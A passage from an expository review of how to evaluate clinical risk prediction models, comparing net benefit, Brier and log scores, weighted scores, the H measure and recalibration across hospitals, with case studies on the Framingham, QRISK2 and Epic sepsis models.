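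*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests raising the cut-off to the value that gives the most net benefit within the limit. The exchange rate between true and false positives should stay the same, because a shortage of staff doesn't change how much a treatment helps or harms.

A limit on capacity makes discrimination more important relative to calibration. Suppose the doctor's threshold is 15% but the clinic can treat only 100 of the 1,000 patients. With A, it treats 100 of the patients with a predicted risk of 30%, and about 30 of them have the event, for a net benefit of 0.018. With the unrepaired B, it treats 100 of the patients with a predicted risk of 70%, and 42 or 43 have the event, for a net benefit of 0.032. A was better at this threshold without the limit, but B is now better even before recalibration because the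 clinic uses only the order of the patients. Calibration still matters for deciding whether to fill all the places. At a threshold of 50%, the clinic would do better to leave the places empty than to treat B's 100 patients.

When places are scarce, predicted risk may be the wrong basis for ranking patients. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) estimated survival under different rules for admitting patients to intensive care. With realistic limits on beds, admitting by predicted risk led to lower survival than an estimated optimal rule in one set of analyses. In another set, the two approaches gave similar survival over much of the range. The first result suggests that the patients at highest risk aren't always those who gain the most from a bed. Net benefit can't detect this because it assumes that every true positive gains the same amount. To test that assumption, researchers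 need to estimate how the effect of treatment differs between patients, which they can't do by improving the risk model.

### Cost curves

Computer scientists often use cost curves where medical researchers use decision curves. A cost curve shows losses, so lower is better. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with one type, the Brier curve, whose height at threshold t is

loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × missed events + t × unnecessary treatments],

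with both counted as shares of all patients. At a threshold of 50%, B misses 3% and treats 23% unnecessarily, so its loss is 0.26. A misses all 20% and treats nobody, so its loss is 0.20. A is better, as it was on net benefit.

The two methods always agree at a single threshold, because

net benefit = prevalence − loss ÷ (2(1 − t)).

A model that is harmful at the threshold a clinic uses is therefore still harmful when assessed with cost curves. The methods differ only when results are compared or added up across thresholds. Net benefit gives a true positive the same value at every threshold, while Brier curves keep the combined cost of one missed event and one unnecessary treatment the same.

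Millard and colleagues find that neither assumption holds in general. In prostate cancer screening, for example, younger men may have a lower threshold for biopsy because they have more years of life to gain. Finding a cancer is then worth more in a younger man, so adding up the net benefits of younger and older men would give the younger men too little weight. The evaluator has to work out how harmful each kind of error is in the given situation or, better, read the curve one threshold at a time without adding.

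Van Calster and colleagues describe another variant, expected cost, in which the evaluator sets the cost of each type of error and then finds the cut-off that minimizes the average cost. When a missed malignancy was counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the best cut-off for ADNEX was 6% before recalibration and 15% after it. The expected cost was 0.355 both times, because recalibration did not change how the women were ranked by risk. Expected cost therefore measures how good decisions could be with the best cut-off, and leaves out the loss that would result if doctors applied their usual 10% cut-off to miscalibrated risks. Net benefit is more relevant for a model that will be used as it is.

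### Relative utility

Net benefit can't exceed the prevalence, so some evaluators divide it by the prevalence to get standardized net benefit. A high value can be misleading. At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX has a standardized net benefit of 0.91, but operating extensively on everyone has one of 0.88.

Relative utility corrects for that by measuring the gain over the better default strategy:

relative utility = (net benefit − better default) ÷ (prevalence − better default).

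For ADNEX this is 0.014 ÷ 0.057 = 0.25. At a threshold of 15%, A scores 0.21 and the recalibrated B scores 0.50. Naming varies between papers, so readers should check the formula. Millard and colleagues, for example, use "relative utility" for net benefit divided by prevalence.

*Interpreting Relative Utility for Probabilistic Predictions* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that even the best model possible with the available information can score below 1, because a score of 1 requires treating every patient who has the event and nobody else, which means knowing the outcomes in advance. ADNEX's score therefore doesn't mean that it achieves a quarter of what a better model could. Suppose five patients each have a true risk of 20%, a model predicts exactly 20% for all of them, and one has the event. At a threshold of 10%, the doctor treats all five, just as without a model, so the relative utility is 0,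 even though no model with the same information could do better.

The zero is still informative, because knowing these patients' risks doesn't change their treatment. But the distance to 1 combines errors in the predictions with uncertainty that the predictors can't remove. The evaluator needs the upper envelope curve to find out how much recalibration could add at a given threshold. Measuring how much new predictors could add requires collecting them and fitting a new model.

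## Choosing a score whose weights fit the clinic

Net benefit measures a model's performance at one threshold at a time. A proper score gives one number for all purposes, so it must put calibration and discrimination on a common scale. In the Brier score, an extra 0.01 of miscalibration cancels 0.01 of extra resolution. B has 0.024 more resolution than A but 0.044 more miscalibration, so its Brier score is worse by 0.020. This one-to-one weighting comes from the formula rather than from anyone at the hospital, and whether it suits a clinic depends on which treatment thresholds the formula gives the most weight.

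### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Half the height of the Brier curve at threshold t is the loss

L(t) = t × (false-positive share) + (1 − t) × (false-negative share),

with both shares taken out of all patients. The Brier score is twice the integral of L(t) over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

The proof needs only one patient, with predicted risk p. If the patient doesn't have the event, the doctor treats by mistake at every threshold t up to p, and integrating t from 0 to p gives p²/2. If the patient does have the event, the doctor fails to treat at every threshold above p, and integrating 1 − t from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. Doubling these gives p² and (1 − p)², the patient's squared error in each case.

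For model A, the calculation has three parts:

| Thresholds | Patients treated | L(t) | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Everyone | 0.8t | 0.004 |
| 10–30% | The 500 at 30% | 0.35t + 0.05(1 − t) | 0.022 |
| 30–100% | No one | 0.2(1 − t) | 0.049 |

The total is 0.075, half of A's Brier score of 0.150. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from thresholds above 30%, where the model gives no benefit because a doctor using A treats nobody.

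The Brier score weights every threshold equally, including those no clinician would use. Half the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which imply that an unnecessary treatment is worse than a missed event. Clinicians' thresholds for ovarian surgery ranged from 5% to 40%, and that range gets only 35% of the weight.

Dividing both models' Brier scores by threshold shows where B loses:

| Thresholds | A | B |
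|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 10–20% | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| 20–42.5% | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 42.5–70% | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| 70–100% | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| All | 0.150 | 0.170 |

B's deficit between the 42.5% and 70% thresholds is 0.030, more than its overall deficit of 0.020. B would therefore have the better total in a clinic that never uses thresholds in that range.

The relative weight of miscalibration and resolution also depends on the threshold. Siegert's subtraction works on L(t) as it does on any score. At a threshold of 15%, miscalibration adds 0.060 to B's score and resolution subtracts the same amount. At 25%, miscalibration adds nothing and resolution subtracts 0.070. At 50%, miscalibration adds 0.030 and resolution subtracts nothing, because even the recalibrated B would lead the doctor to treat nobody. The Brier score averages over all of these thresholds.

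### What the log score weights

Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, credit Schervish (1989) with the general result. Any proper score that gives no penalty to a correct prediction of 0% or 100% is a weighted average of L(t), and different scores use different weights. For the log score,

log score = ∫ L(t) ÷ [t(1 − t)] dt.

A threshold of 10% gets 2.8 times the weight of a 50% threshold, and a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times the weight. The range from 1% to 10% counts slightly more than the range from 10% to 50%. These weights may suit a test for ruling out a deadly disease, where doctors act on risks of 1% or 2%, but they are symmetric, so thresholds around 99% count just as much as those around 1%.

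The log score's weights grow without limit towards 0 and 1, so a single event in a patient given a risk of zero makes the score infinite. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the ASSA solar flare forecasts have an infinite log score for this reason, while MCSTAT's log score is 0.587, even though ASSA beats MCSTAT on the Brier score.

### When the Brier score picks the wrong test

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, looked for ordinary clinical situations in which the Brier score favours the worse option. One example is cancer surgery, where the event to predict is whether the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does fairly little harm, but missing the spread lets the cancer return, so surgeons should remove the nodes even when the risk of spread is low.

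They assumed a prevalence of 20% and a model with an AUC of 0.75, then added one to its log-odds to make the risks too high, or subtracted one to make them too low. They also considered two tests that give only a positive or negative result. The sensitive test is positive in 95% of patients with the event and negative in 50% of those without it. For the specific test, these figures are 50% and 95%.

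| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, well calibrated | 0.1386 | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Model, risks too high | 0.1708 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Model, risks too low | 0.1540 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |
| Sensitive test | 0.4100 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
| Specific test | 0.1400 | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Treat everyone | 0.8000 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0 |
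| Treat no one | 0.2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that overestimates has a worse Brier score than the one that underestimates, but a higher net benefit at all three thresholds. The underestimating model must therefore make up the difference at thresholds above 20%, which are irrelevant to this surgery. (Neither is attractive as it stands. At a 5% threshold, the first barely beats treating everyone and the second does worse.)

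The sensitive test has the lower loss at every threshold below 20%, and the specific test has the lower loss at every threshold above it. The Brier score covers all thresholds, so the range that favors the specific test is four times as wide. Because the tests give only positive or negative results, the Brier scores in the table treat these as predictions of 100% and 0%. When Assel and colleagues instead used the event rate among patients with each result as the prediction, the gap shrank, but the specific test still scored better, at 0.1169 against 0.1386 for the sensitive test.

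The Brier score can also rank the more sensitive test first when specificity matters more. At a prevalence of 70%, they compared a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity with one that had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The Brier score, where lower is better, is better for the first test (0.1090 against 0.1207). But if unnecessary treatment is so harmful that the threshold for treating is 80%, net benefit is higher for the second (0.44 against 0.39).

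Assel and colleagues cite a study in which researchers chose models by Brier score and recommended them for setting fertility drug doses. In a study of Zika infection, a test with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

### What a proper score is for

One could reply that a proper score is meant to measure the quality of probabilities, not to decide whether a model should be used in the clinic. Hoessly (2025) makes this distinction in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*. The Brier score rewards predictions for being close to the true probabilities, and an evaluator can then study the clinical consequences, for example with net benefit. Sadatsafavi and colleagues likewise class the Brier and log scores as measures of overall performance and net benefit as a measure of clinical utility.

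The row for treating everyone supports the reply. Its Brier score is very poor, at 0.80, because Assel and colleagues entered the strategy as a prediction of 100% for each patient. But a surgeon who operates on everyone at a 5% threshold needn't believe that everyone has the event. Predicting 20% for each patient leads to the same operations and has a Brier score of 0.16. The 0.80 therefore reflects the unrealistic probabilities and doesn't measure the value of operating on everyone.

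Assel and colleagues agree that the score measures the overall quality of predictions, and they have used it in early model development. But they object to using it to decide whether to adopt a model, or which of two models to adopt.

I think that objection holds only for imperfect predictions, but all available predictions are imperfect. The true risks have the best expected value under every proper score and the best expected net benefit at every threshold. The well-calibrated model in the table likewise beats both distorted versions on every measure. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize different errors, and a clinic's thresholds are relevant to those weights.

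### Choosing the weights

An evaluator who doesn't want to weight all thresholds equally can choose other weights. Zhu and colleagues define a weighted Brier score as the integral of L(t) × w(t), where w is a distribution over thresholds with a total weight of 1. Equal weights give half the ordinary Brier score. The score is strictly proper if w is positive everywhere.

They describe w with a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. Beta(2,8) peaks at 12.5%, where a missed event is seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and puts 5% of its weight above about 43%. Beta(3,15) has the same peak but is narrower. An evaluator might choose it when patients have similar priorities, or when more confident about the threshold.

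The weighted score splits into the same three terms as before. For A and B:

| | Equal weights | Beta(2,8) |
|---|---|---|
| B's miscalibration | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| B's resolution | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| A's resolution | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty | 0.080 | 0.112 |
| A's score | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| B's score | 0.085 | 0.092 |

B now has the better score. Its miscalibration term is about the same size as before, but its resolution term is more than twice as large, because B separates patients well at the thresholds that now have most of the weight.

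Zhu and colleagues show that the weights can also change the miscalibration term. They simulated two models with identical discrimination, one with exaggerated risks above 50% and the other below 50%. Under equal weights, both had a miscalibration of 0.0072. Under Beta(2,5), which puts more weight on low thresholds, miscalibration was 0.0009 for the first model and 0.0158 for the second.

Zhu and colleagues then tried the score on 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 men with prostate cancer under surveillance. One model had an AUC of 0.76 and was well calibrated on average. The other had an AUC of 0.78 but predicted too many high-grade cancers, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.73. The ordinary Brier score didn't clearly separate them, but the first model did clearly better under both Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15). The comparison was partly artificial, since they gave the second model a simulated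 predictor and trained it on biopsy results with simulated errors. The result is a reason not to use the second model as it stands, but after recalibration its better ranking would probably give it the better score.

Zhu and colleagues suggest finding the distribution by showing physicians a representative set of patients with their predicted risks and asking whom they would treat. The agreement between the two distributions suggests that the exact shape may not matter much.

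Multiplying the squared errors of patients with the event by a fixed number, such as nine, makes the score improper. With a weight of nine, the best expected score for a patient with a true risk of 10% would come from predicting 50%. Zhu and colleagues also reject such weights as inconsistent with decision theory.

### The H measure

David Hand proposed a related measure, the H measure, in 2009 as a replacement for the AUC. For a calibrated model, the AUC can be written as a weighted average of the loss over thresholds, but the weights depend on the distribution of the model's own predictions. Two models for the same disease therefore get different weights, even though the harm of a missed cancer doesn't depend on which model is used. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) compare this to choosing a measuring instrument according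 to the object being measured.

The H measure uses the same weights for every model. Like the upper envelope curve, it uses the best cut-off on the model's predictions at each t. It averages the resulting losses and rescales the average so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The H measure always uses the best cut-off, so miscalibration does not affect it. With Beta(2,8) weights, it is 0.39 for B, before and after recalibration, and 0.13 for A. Zhu and colleagues show that for a calibrated model, the H measure equals the weighted Brier score scaled against the null model. Before recalibration, B's scaled score is only 0.18, so miscalibration lowers it by 0.21 under those weights.

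Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend reporting the measure twice, once with weights chosen for the problem and once with a standard distribution. Their standard distribution peaks at the prevalence because they consider missing a member of the rarer class usually more serious. That is a weak basis for a clinical choice, since a common disease can be more serious than a rare one. The distribution is also so wide that, at a prevalence of 20%, about a third of its weight lies above 50%.

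### Murphy curves

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the Brier curve, also called a Murphy curve. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* explains that the area under this curve is the Brier score, and that the curve's height at the 50% cut-off is the share of patients misclassified there.

If one model's curve is never above another's, that model does at least as well under every proper score and at every threshold. NOAA's solar flare forecasts beat ASSA's in this way, and the recalibrated B beats A, so neither choice requires a discussion of weights. The curves for A and for B before recalibration cross, as their decision curves do, so the clinic can't tell from the plot which model is better overall, but it can see which thresholds it needs to discuss.

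### Limiting the score to a clinical range

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, answer Assel and colleagues by averaging the loss only over thresholds that clinicians consider plausible. The evaluator specifies a lowest threshold a and a highest threshold b. No integration is necessary:

1. Move every prediction below a up to a and every prediction above b down to b, then calculate the Brier score.
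2. Do the same with the outcomes, treating 0 as a and 1 as b, and subtract the resulting score.
3. Divide by 2(b − a) to get the average loss.

(The main theorem in the paper omits the factor of two, but the proof in its appendix includes it.)

For a range of 5% to 40%, B's prediction of 70% becomes 40%, and its Brier score becomes 0.140. The outcomes score 0.074, so B's average loss is (0.140 − 0.074) ÷ 0.7 = 0.094. A's predictions are already within the range, so its Brier score stays at 0.150 and its average loss is (0.150 − 0.074) ÷ 0.7 = 0.109. B is better, as it was with the Beta weights.

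The method also reverses the ranking of the two tests in Assel and colleagues' example. The average loss over thresholds from 5% to 20% is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one.

Two bounds are easier to agree on than a Beta distribution, and Flores and colleagues argue that clinicians can't easily say how spread out such a distribution should be. However, the score based on two bounds is proper but not strictly proper. B's 70% gets the same score as 45% or 95% would, since all three count as 40%. A hospital that shows the predicted probabilities to patients therefore also needs to check calibration outside the bounds.

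Flores and colleagues' case study concerns tamoxifen, which some women take to prevent breast cancer. Recommended risk thresholds for taking it range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had adjusted to work well around 2%. That model had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. Over the recommended range of thresholds it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662 (before dividing by the width of the range).

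The win is less impressive because the three losing models were worse than having no model. Giving tamoxifen to every woman would score at most 0.00062 on the same scale, whatever the prevalence. A model's range-limited score still needs to be compared with the scores for treating everyone and treating no one.

### When the prevalence is uncertain

A clinic may know its threshold but not how common the disease will be among its patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the log score for this case. The user specifies the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. The score adjusts the predictions to each prevalence in that range and averages the net benefit.

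A range of prevalences works like a range of thresholds. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on patients half of whom have the event, and the clinic treats anyone whose risk is at least 10%. If the clinic's prevalence is 20%, the adjustment divides the predicted odds by four, so the 10% threshold corresponds to an original prediction of 31%. If the prevalence is 10%, the threshold corresponds to an original prediction of 50%. As prevalence varies between 10% and 20%, the treatment decision changes only for patients with original predictions between 31% and 50%, and calibration matters most there.

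The average is uniform in log-odds, so prevalences from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 get about as much weight as those from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The ordinary log score covers every prevalence from 0 to 1, a range too broad to be useful in a clinic.

The method assumes that patients with the disease look the same everywhere, as do patients without it, and that only their proportions change. It also assumes that the relative cost is known. Allowing for uncertainty in both the cost and the prevalence produces formulas that the paper describes as too opaque for routine use.

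The paper illustrates the approach with predictions of death in intensive care. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. Splitting the average performance showed that predictions for African American patients were sharper but severely miscalibrated, while predictions for Caucasian patients had almost no miscalibration. Sharpness and miscalibration were measured in the same units, so the evaluator could weigh one against the other, which isn't possible with an AUC and a separate calibration index. The sample was too small to support conclusions about the groups themselves.

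### When one number is still needed

These methods differ mainly in what they ask of the user:

| Method | What the user specifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brier or log score | Nothing | One number, with fixed weights |
| Net benefit | One threshold | One number |
| Weighted Brier score | A distribution of thresholds | One number and its split |
| H measure | A distribution of thresholds | One number for discrimination |
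| Murphy curve | Nothing | A curve |
| Range-limited Brier score | Lowest and highest threshold | One number |
| Prevalence-adjusted log score | Relative cost, lowest and highest prevalence | One number |

A curve is usually enough for deciding whether to adopt a finished model, because people can look at it and discuss the thresholds. But a training algorithm needs a single quantity to improve, a developer comparing hundreds of candidate models needs a rule for choosing one, and a forecasting contest needs a way to rank its entries.

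The ordinary log or Brier score remains a sensible default for training. Both change smoothly with the predictions, so every patient contributes information. Net benefit at a threshold changes only when a prediction crosses that threshold, which makes net benefit hard to optimise and sensitive to a few patients.

Some researchers want to train on net benefit. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, cite a 2025 hypothesis by Vickers and colleagues that doing so may produce more useful models. Chi and Birbil's method builds a points system with small whole-number coefficients, chosen to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at preset thresholds. On eight public datasets and a large credit dataset, it was competitive with or better than standard methods. Finding the best coefficients is computationally hard, so they use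 an approximate search for large datasets. Flores, Schiff and colleagues, however, cite Pfohl and colleagues (2022), who concluded that ordinary training followed by recalibration maximises net benefit overall. The case for changing the training objective seems strongest for very simple models, which can't fit the risks well everywhere.

Clinical weights are better used in model selection. A developer can train every candidate with the log score, recalibrate each one, and choose the one with the lowest average loss over the clinic's range. If the clinic will always treat a fixed number of top-ranked patients, the best candidate is the one with the most true positives among them. Precision, recall and net benefit then all rank the candidates the same way.

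The developer should choose the range or distribution of thresholds before seeing the results. Model A scores better than the unrepaired model B with equal weights but worse over thresholds from 5% to 40%, so anyone who chose the weights afterwards could make either model look better.

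## Moving a model to a new hospital or a later year

Every score so far measures a model on one group of patients. A hospital that installs the model will use it on other patients, and those patients will change from year to year. All three terms of the split can then change, even though the formula stays the same.

### Recalibrated B at a second clinic

Suppose a second clinic installs the recalibrated B, which predicts 5% for its low-risk group and 42.5% for its high-risk group. The prevalence of the event there is 10% instead of 20%. Patients with the event have the same characteristics at both clinics, as do patients without it. B therefore still puts 85% of patients with the event in the high-risk group (its sensitivity) and 71% of patients without it in the low-risk group (its specificity).

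Among 1,000 patients at the clinic, the high-risk group contains 85 with the event and 259 without it, a rate of 24.7%. The low-risk group contains 15 with the event and 641 without it, a rate of 2.3%. B was perfectly calibrated at the first hospital, but its predictions here are about twice the true rates. The AUC is still 0.781 because it depends only on how the predictions are distributed among patients with the event and among patients without it, and neither distribution has changed.

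The Brier score falls from 0.126 to 0.090, which looks like an improvement. But the clinic's null score is also 0.090, so on this score B is no better than quoting 10% to everyone. The uncertainty term fell by 0.070, which hid a new miscalibration of 0.011 and a drop of 0.022 in resolution. (On the log score, B still beats the null model, by 0.294 to 0.325.)

Resolution drops because event rates of 2.3% and 24.7% are closer to the prevalence than 5% and 42.5% were, not because B ranks patients less well. Comparing raw resolution terms between hospitals is therefore as misleading as comparing raw Brier scores.

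B can now do harm. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 30% would treat the high-risk group because B predicts a 42.5% risk, although only 24.7% of these patients have the event. At any threshold between those two figures, treating no one would be better than following B.

### Correcting the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the repair. The odds of the event in a group equal the odds in the whole clinic multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the event who fall into that group divided by the share of patients without it who do. For B's high-risk group the ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.2875 = 2.96 in both places, so only the clinic's overall odds need replacing. If the prevalence changes from d₁ to d₂,

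new odds = predicted odds × [d₂ ÷ (1 − d₂)] ÷ [d₁ ÷ (1 − d₁)].

Going from a prevalence of 20% to 10% multiplies the odds by (1/9) ÷ (1/4) = 4/9. This changes predicted risks of 42.5% to 24.7% and 5% to 2.3%, which removes the miscalibration and lowers the Brier score to 0.079. The correction shifts the intercept by ln(4/9) = −0.81. Even a poor guess at the prevalence would help. If the clinic believed its prevalence was 15%, the corrected score would be 0.082.

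*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) presents a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The incidence was 2.4% in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, so the odds were more than four times as high in Fuzhou. The researchers corrected the resulting miscalibration by changing only the intercept.

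### The same prevalence, reached another way

The odds correction is wrong if the prevalence fell for a different reason. Suppose a clinic sees 133 high-risk patients per 1,000 instead of 400, but patients with a given prediction have the event as often as before. The prevalence is again 10%.

| | First hospital | Event rarer, sensitivity and specificity unchanged | Fewer high-risk patients, event rates unchanged |
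|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| High-risk patients per 1,000 | 400 | 344 | 133 |
| Event rates in the two groups | 5%, 42.5% | 2.3%, 24.7% | 5%, 42.5% |
| AUC | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.741 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.126 | 0.090 | 0.074 |

In the last column, B is still perfectly calibrated but its AUC has fallen. Correcting the odds would spoil the calibration and raise the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.079.

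A clinic that knows its prevalence can tell the two situations apart by averaging B's predictions. If the event is rarer among similar-looking patients, the average is 18%, far above the prevalence of 10%. If there are just fewer high-risk patients, the average is 10% and the predictions need no correction.

### Causes, effects and case mix

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect each pattern. Case mix means the kinds of patients a clinic sees. van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the *causes* are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

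A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack in the next ten years from age and diabetes. If the model moves from general practice to a diabetes clinic, the predictors have a different distribution. But a 60-year-old with diabetes should have the same risk in either place, so calibration holds. The AUC can change because it depends on how widely the patients' risks are spread.

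In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings, as when a stroke produces changes on a brain scan. A stroke centre sees more strokes than an ordinary hospital, but a stroke should look the same on a scan in both. When a model moves from an ordinary hospital to a stroke centre, its sensitivity, specificity and AUC therefore stay the same, but its calibration fails because the same scan now implies a higher risk of stroke.

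Some predictors are related to the outcome only through a shared cause. Yellow fingers, for example, predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking becomes rarer, the calibration and discrimination of a model that uses this predictor can both change.

Short proofs support the theory, but there is little evidence from real models. Van Amsterdam compared the AUC in 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models with the AUC in the original studies. As the theory predicts, the relative change in AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about eight times the variance. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration measures, so the comparison could not test the theory's predictions about calibration.

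Real models also mix the two kinds of predictor. For example, a diagnostic model may include age, which the disease doesn't cause. A disease can also look different in different places, because specialist hospitals see more severe or more confusing cases. Reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

The proof of the calibration result also assumes strong calibration. Model A lacks this because, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, half are younger patients whose risk is 5% and half are older patients whose risk is 15%. In a clinic where 80% of that group were older, the event rate would be 13%, and A would be miscalibrated even though the risk at each age was unchanged.

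van Amsterdam draws a surprising conclusion about validation studies. If calibration and discrimination both hold up in a new hospital, the likeliest reason is that its patients resemble the old ones, so the test was an easy one. A diagnostic model that keeps its AUC while its calibration shifts has passed a harder test. This is a useful way to read a set of validations, though changes in the spread of risk can also cancel out and leave the AUC of a prognostic model the same.

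### The Framingham score in British general practice

British doctors used to estimate cardiovascular risk with a version of the American Framingham equation adapted by NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, compared it with QRISK2, a British model, in two million patients from 364 practices.

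| People aged 35–74 | Framingham | QRISK2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, men | 0.750 | 0.771 |
| AUC, women | 0.776 | 0.802 |
| Men per 1,000 with a predicted risk of 20% or more | 206 | 110 |

Framingham and QRISK2 differ modestly in AUC, and calibration made the larger difference. (The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues gives Framingham the higher AUC, 0.776 against 0.771, but one figure is for women and the other for men.) Framingham overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at all ages, so at the 20% threshold then in use, it selected nearly twice as many men for treatment as QRISK2 did. At a threshold of 15%, QRISK2 selected 191 men, similar to Framingham's number at 20%.

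According to Van Calster and Vickers, Framingham becomes harmful at a risk threshold of about 20%. At 20%, using QRISK2 instead of Framingham was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men with no increase in unnecessary treatment. These figures depend heavily on estimation, since about 78% of patients had no recorded cholesterol ratio and only 14% had ten years of follow-up. But the observed ten-year risk in men was under 9%, so an error of five percentage points is large.

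Framingham is a prognostic model, so a change in the measured risk factors alone shouldn't have worsened its calibration. Something else must have differed, such as the underlying rate of disease or risk factors that the equation left out. QRISK2 includes several of those omitted factors, among them ethnicity, social deprivation and family history.

NICE withdrew its recommendation of Framingham in February 2010. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* explains that the 2023 guideline recommends a later version, QRISK3, and accepts QRISK2 until clinics' software is updated. The threshold for high risk has also fallen to 10%, according to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024). An evaluation that measured net benefit only at 20% would therefore need repeating, even if the model hadn't changed.

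### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each inpatient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, sensitivity at the alert threshold was 33% and only 12% of alerts were correct. The hospital would therefore have received alerts for almost a fifth of its patients and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

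Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model's measured performance can therefore drop at a new hospital because the evaluators define the outcome differently.

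Later studies confirmed the weak average and found wide variation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 patients and got an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

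Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used the same coefficients everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the second as locally trained, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems.

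| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. In the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

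But local training didn't make the scores interchangeable between hospitals. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Discrimination was also weaker at the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, where sepsis was more common and more often began late in the stay. Those centres probably have many patients who are very ill without having sepsis. The odds correction couldn't have fixed this, because the difference is not only in prevalence.

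The AUCs also leave out some of the hardest cases. The model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still used the first. Results for the first version are therefore still relevant.

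### Drift

A model's performance can also decline while it stays at the same hospital, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change over the years. Researchers call this drift. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment, where European clinics now transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them, which may make models that predict a live birth less accurate.

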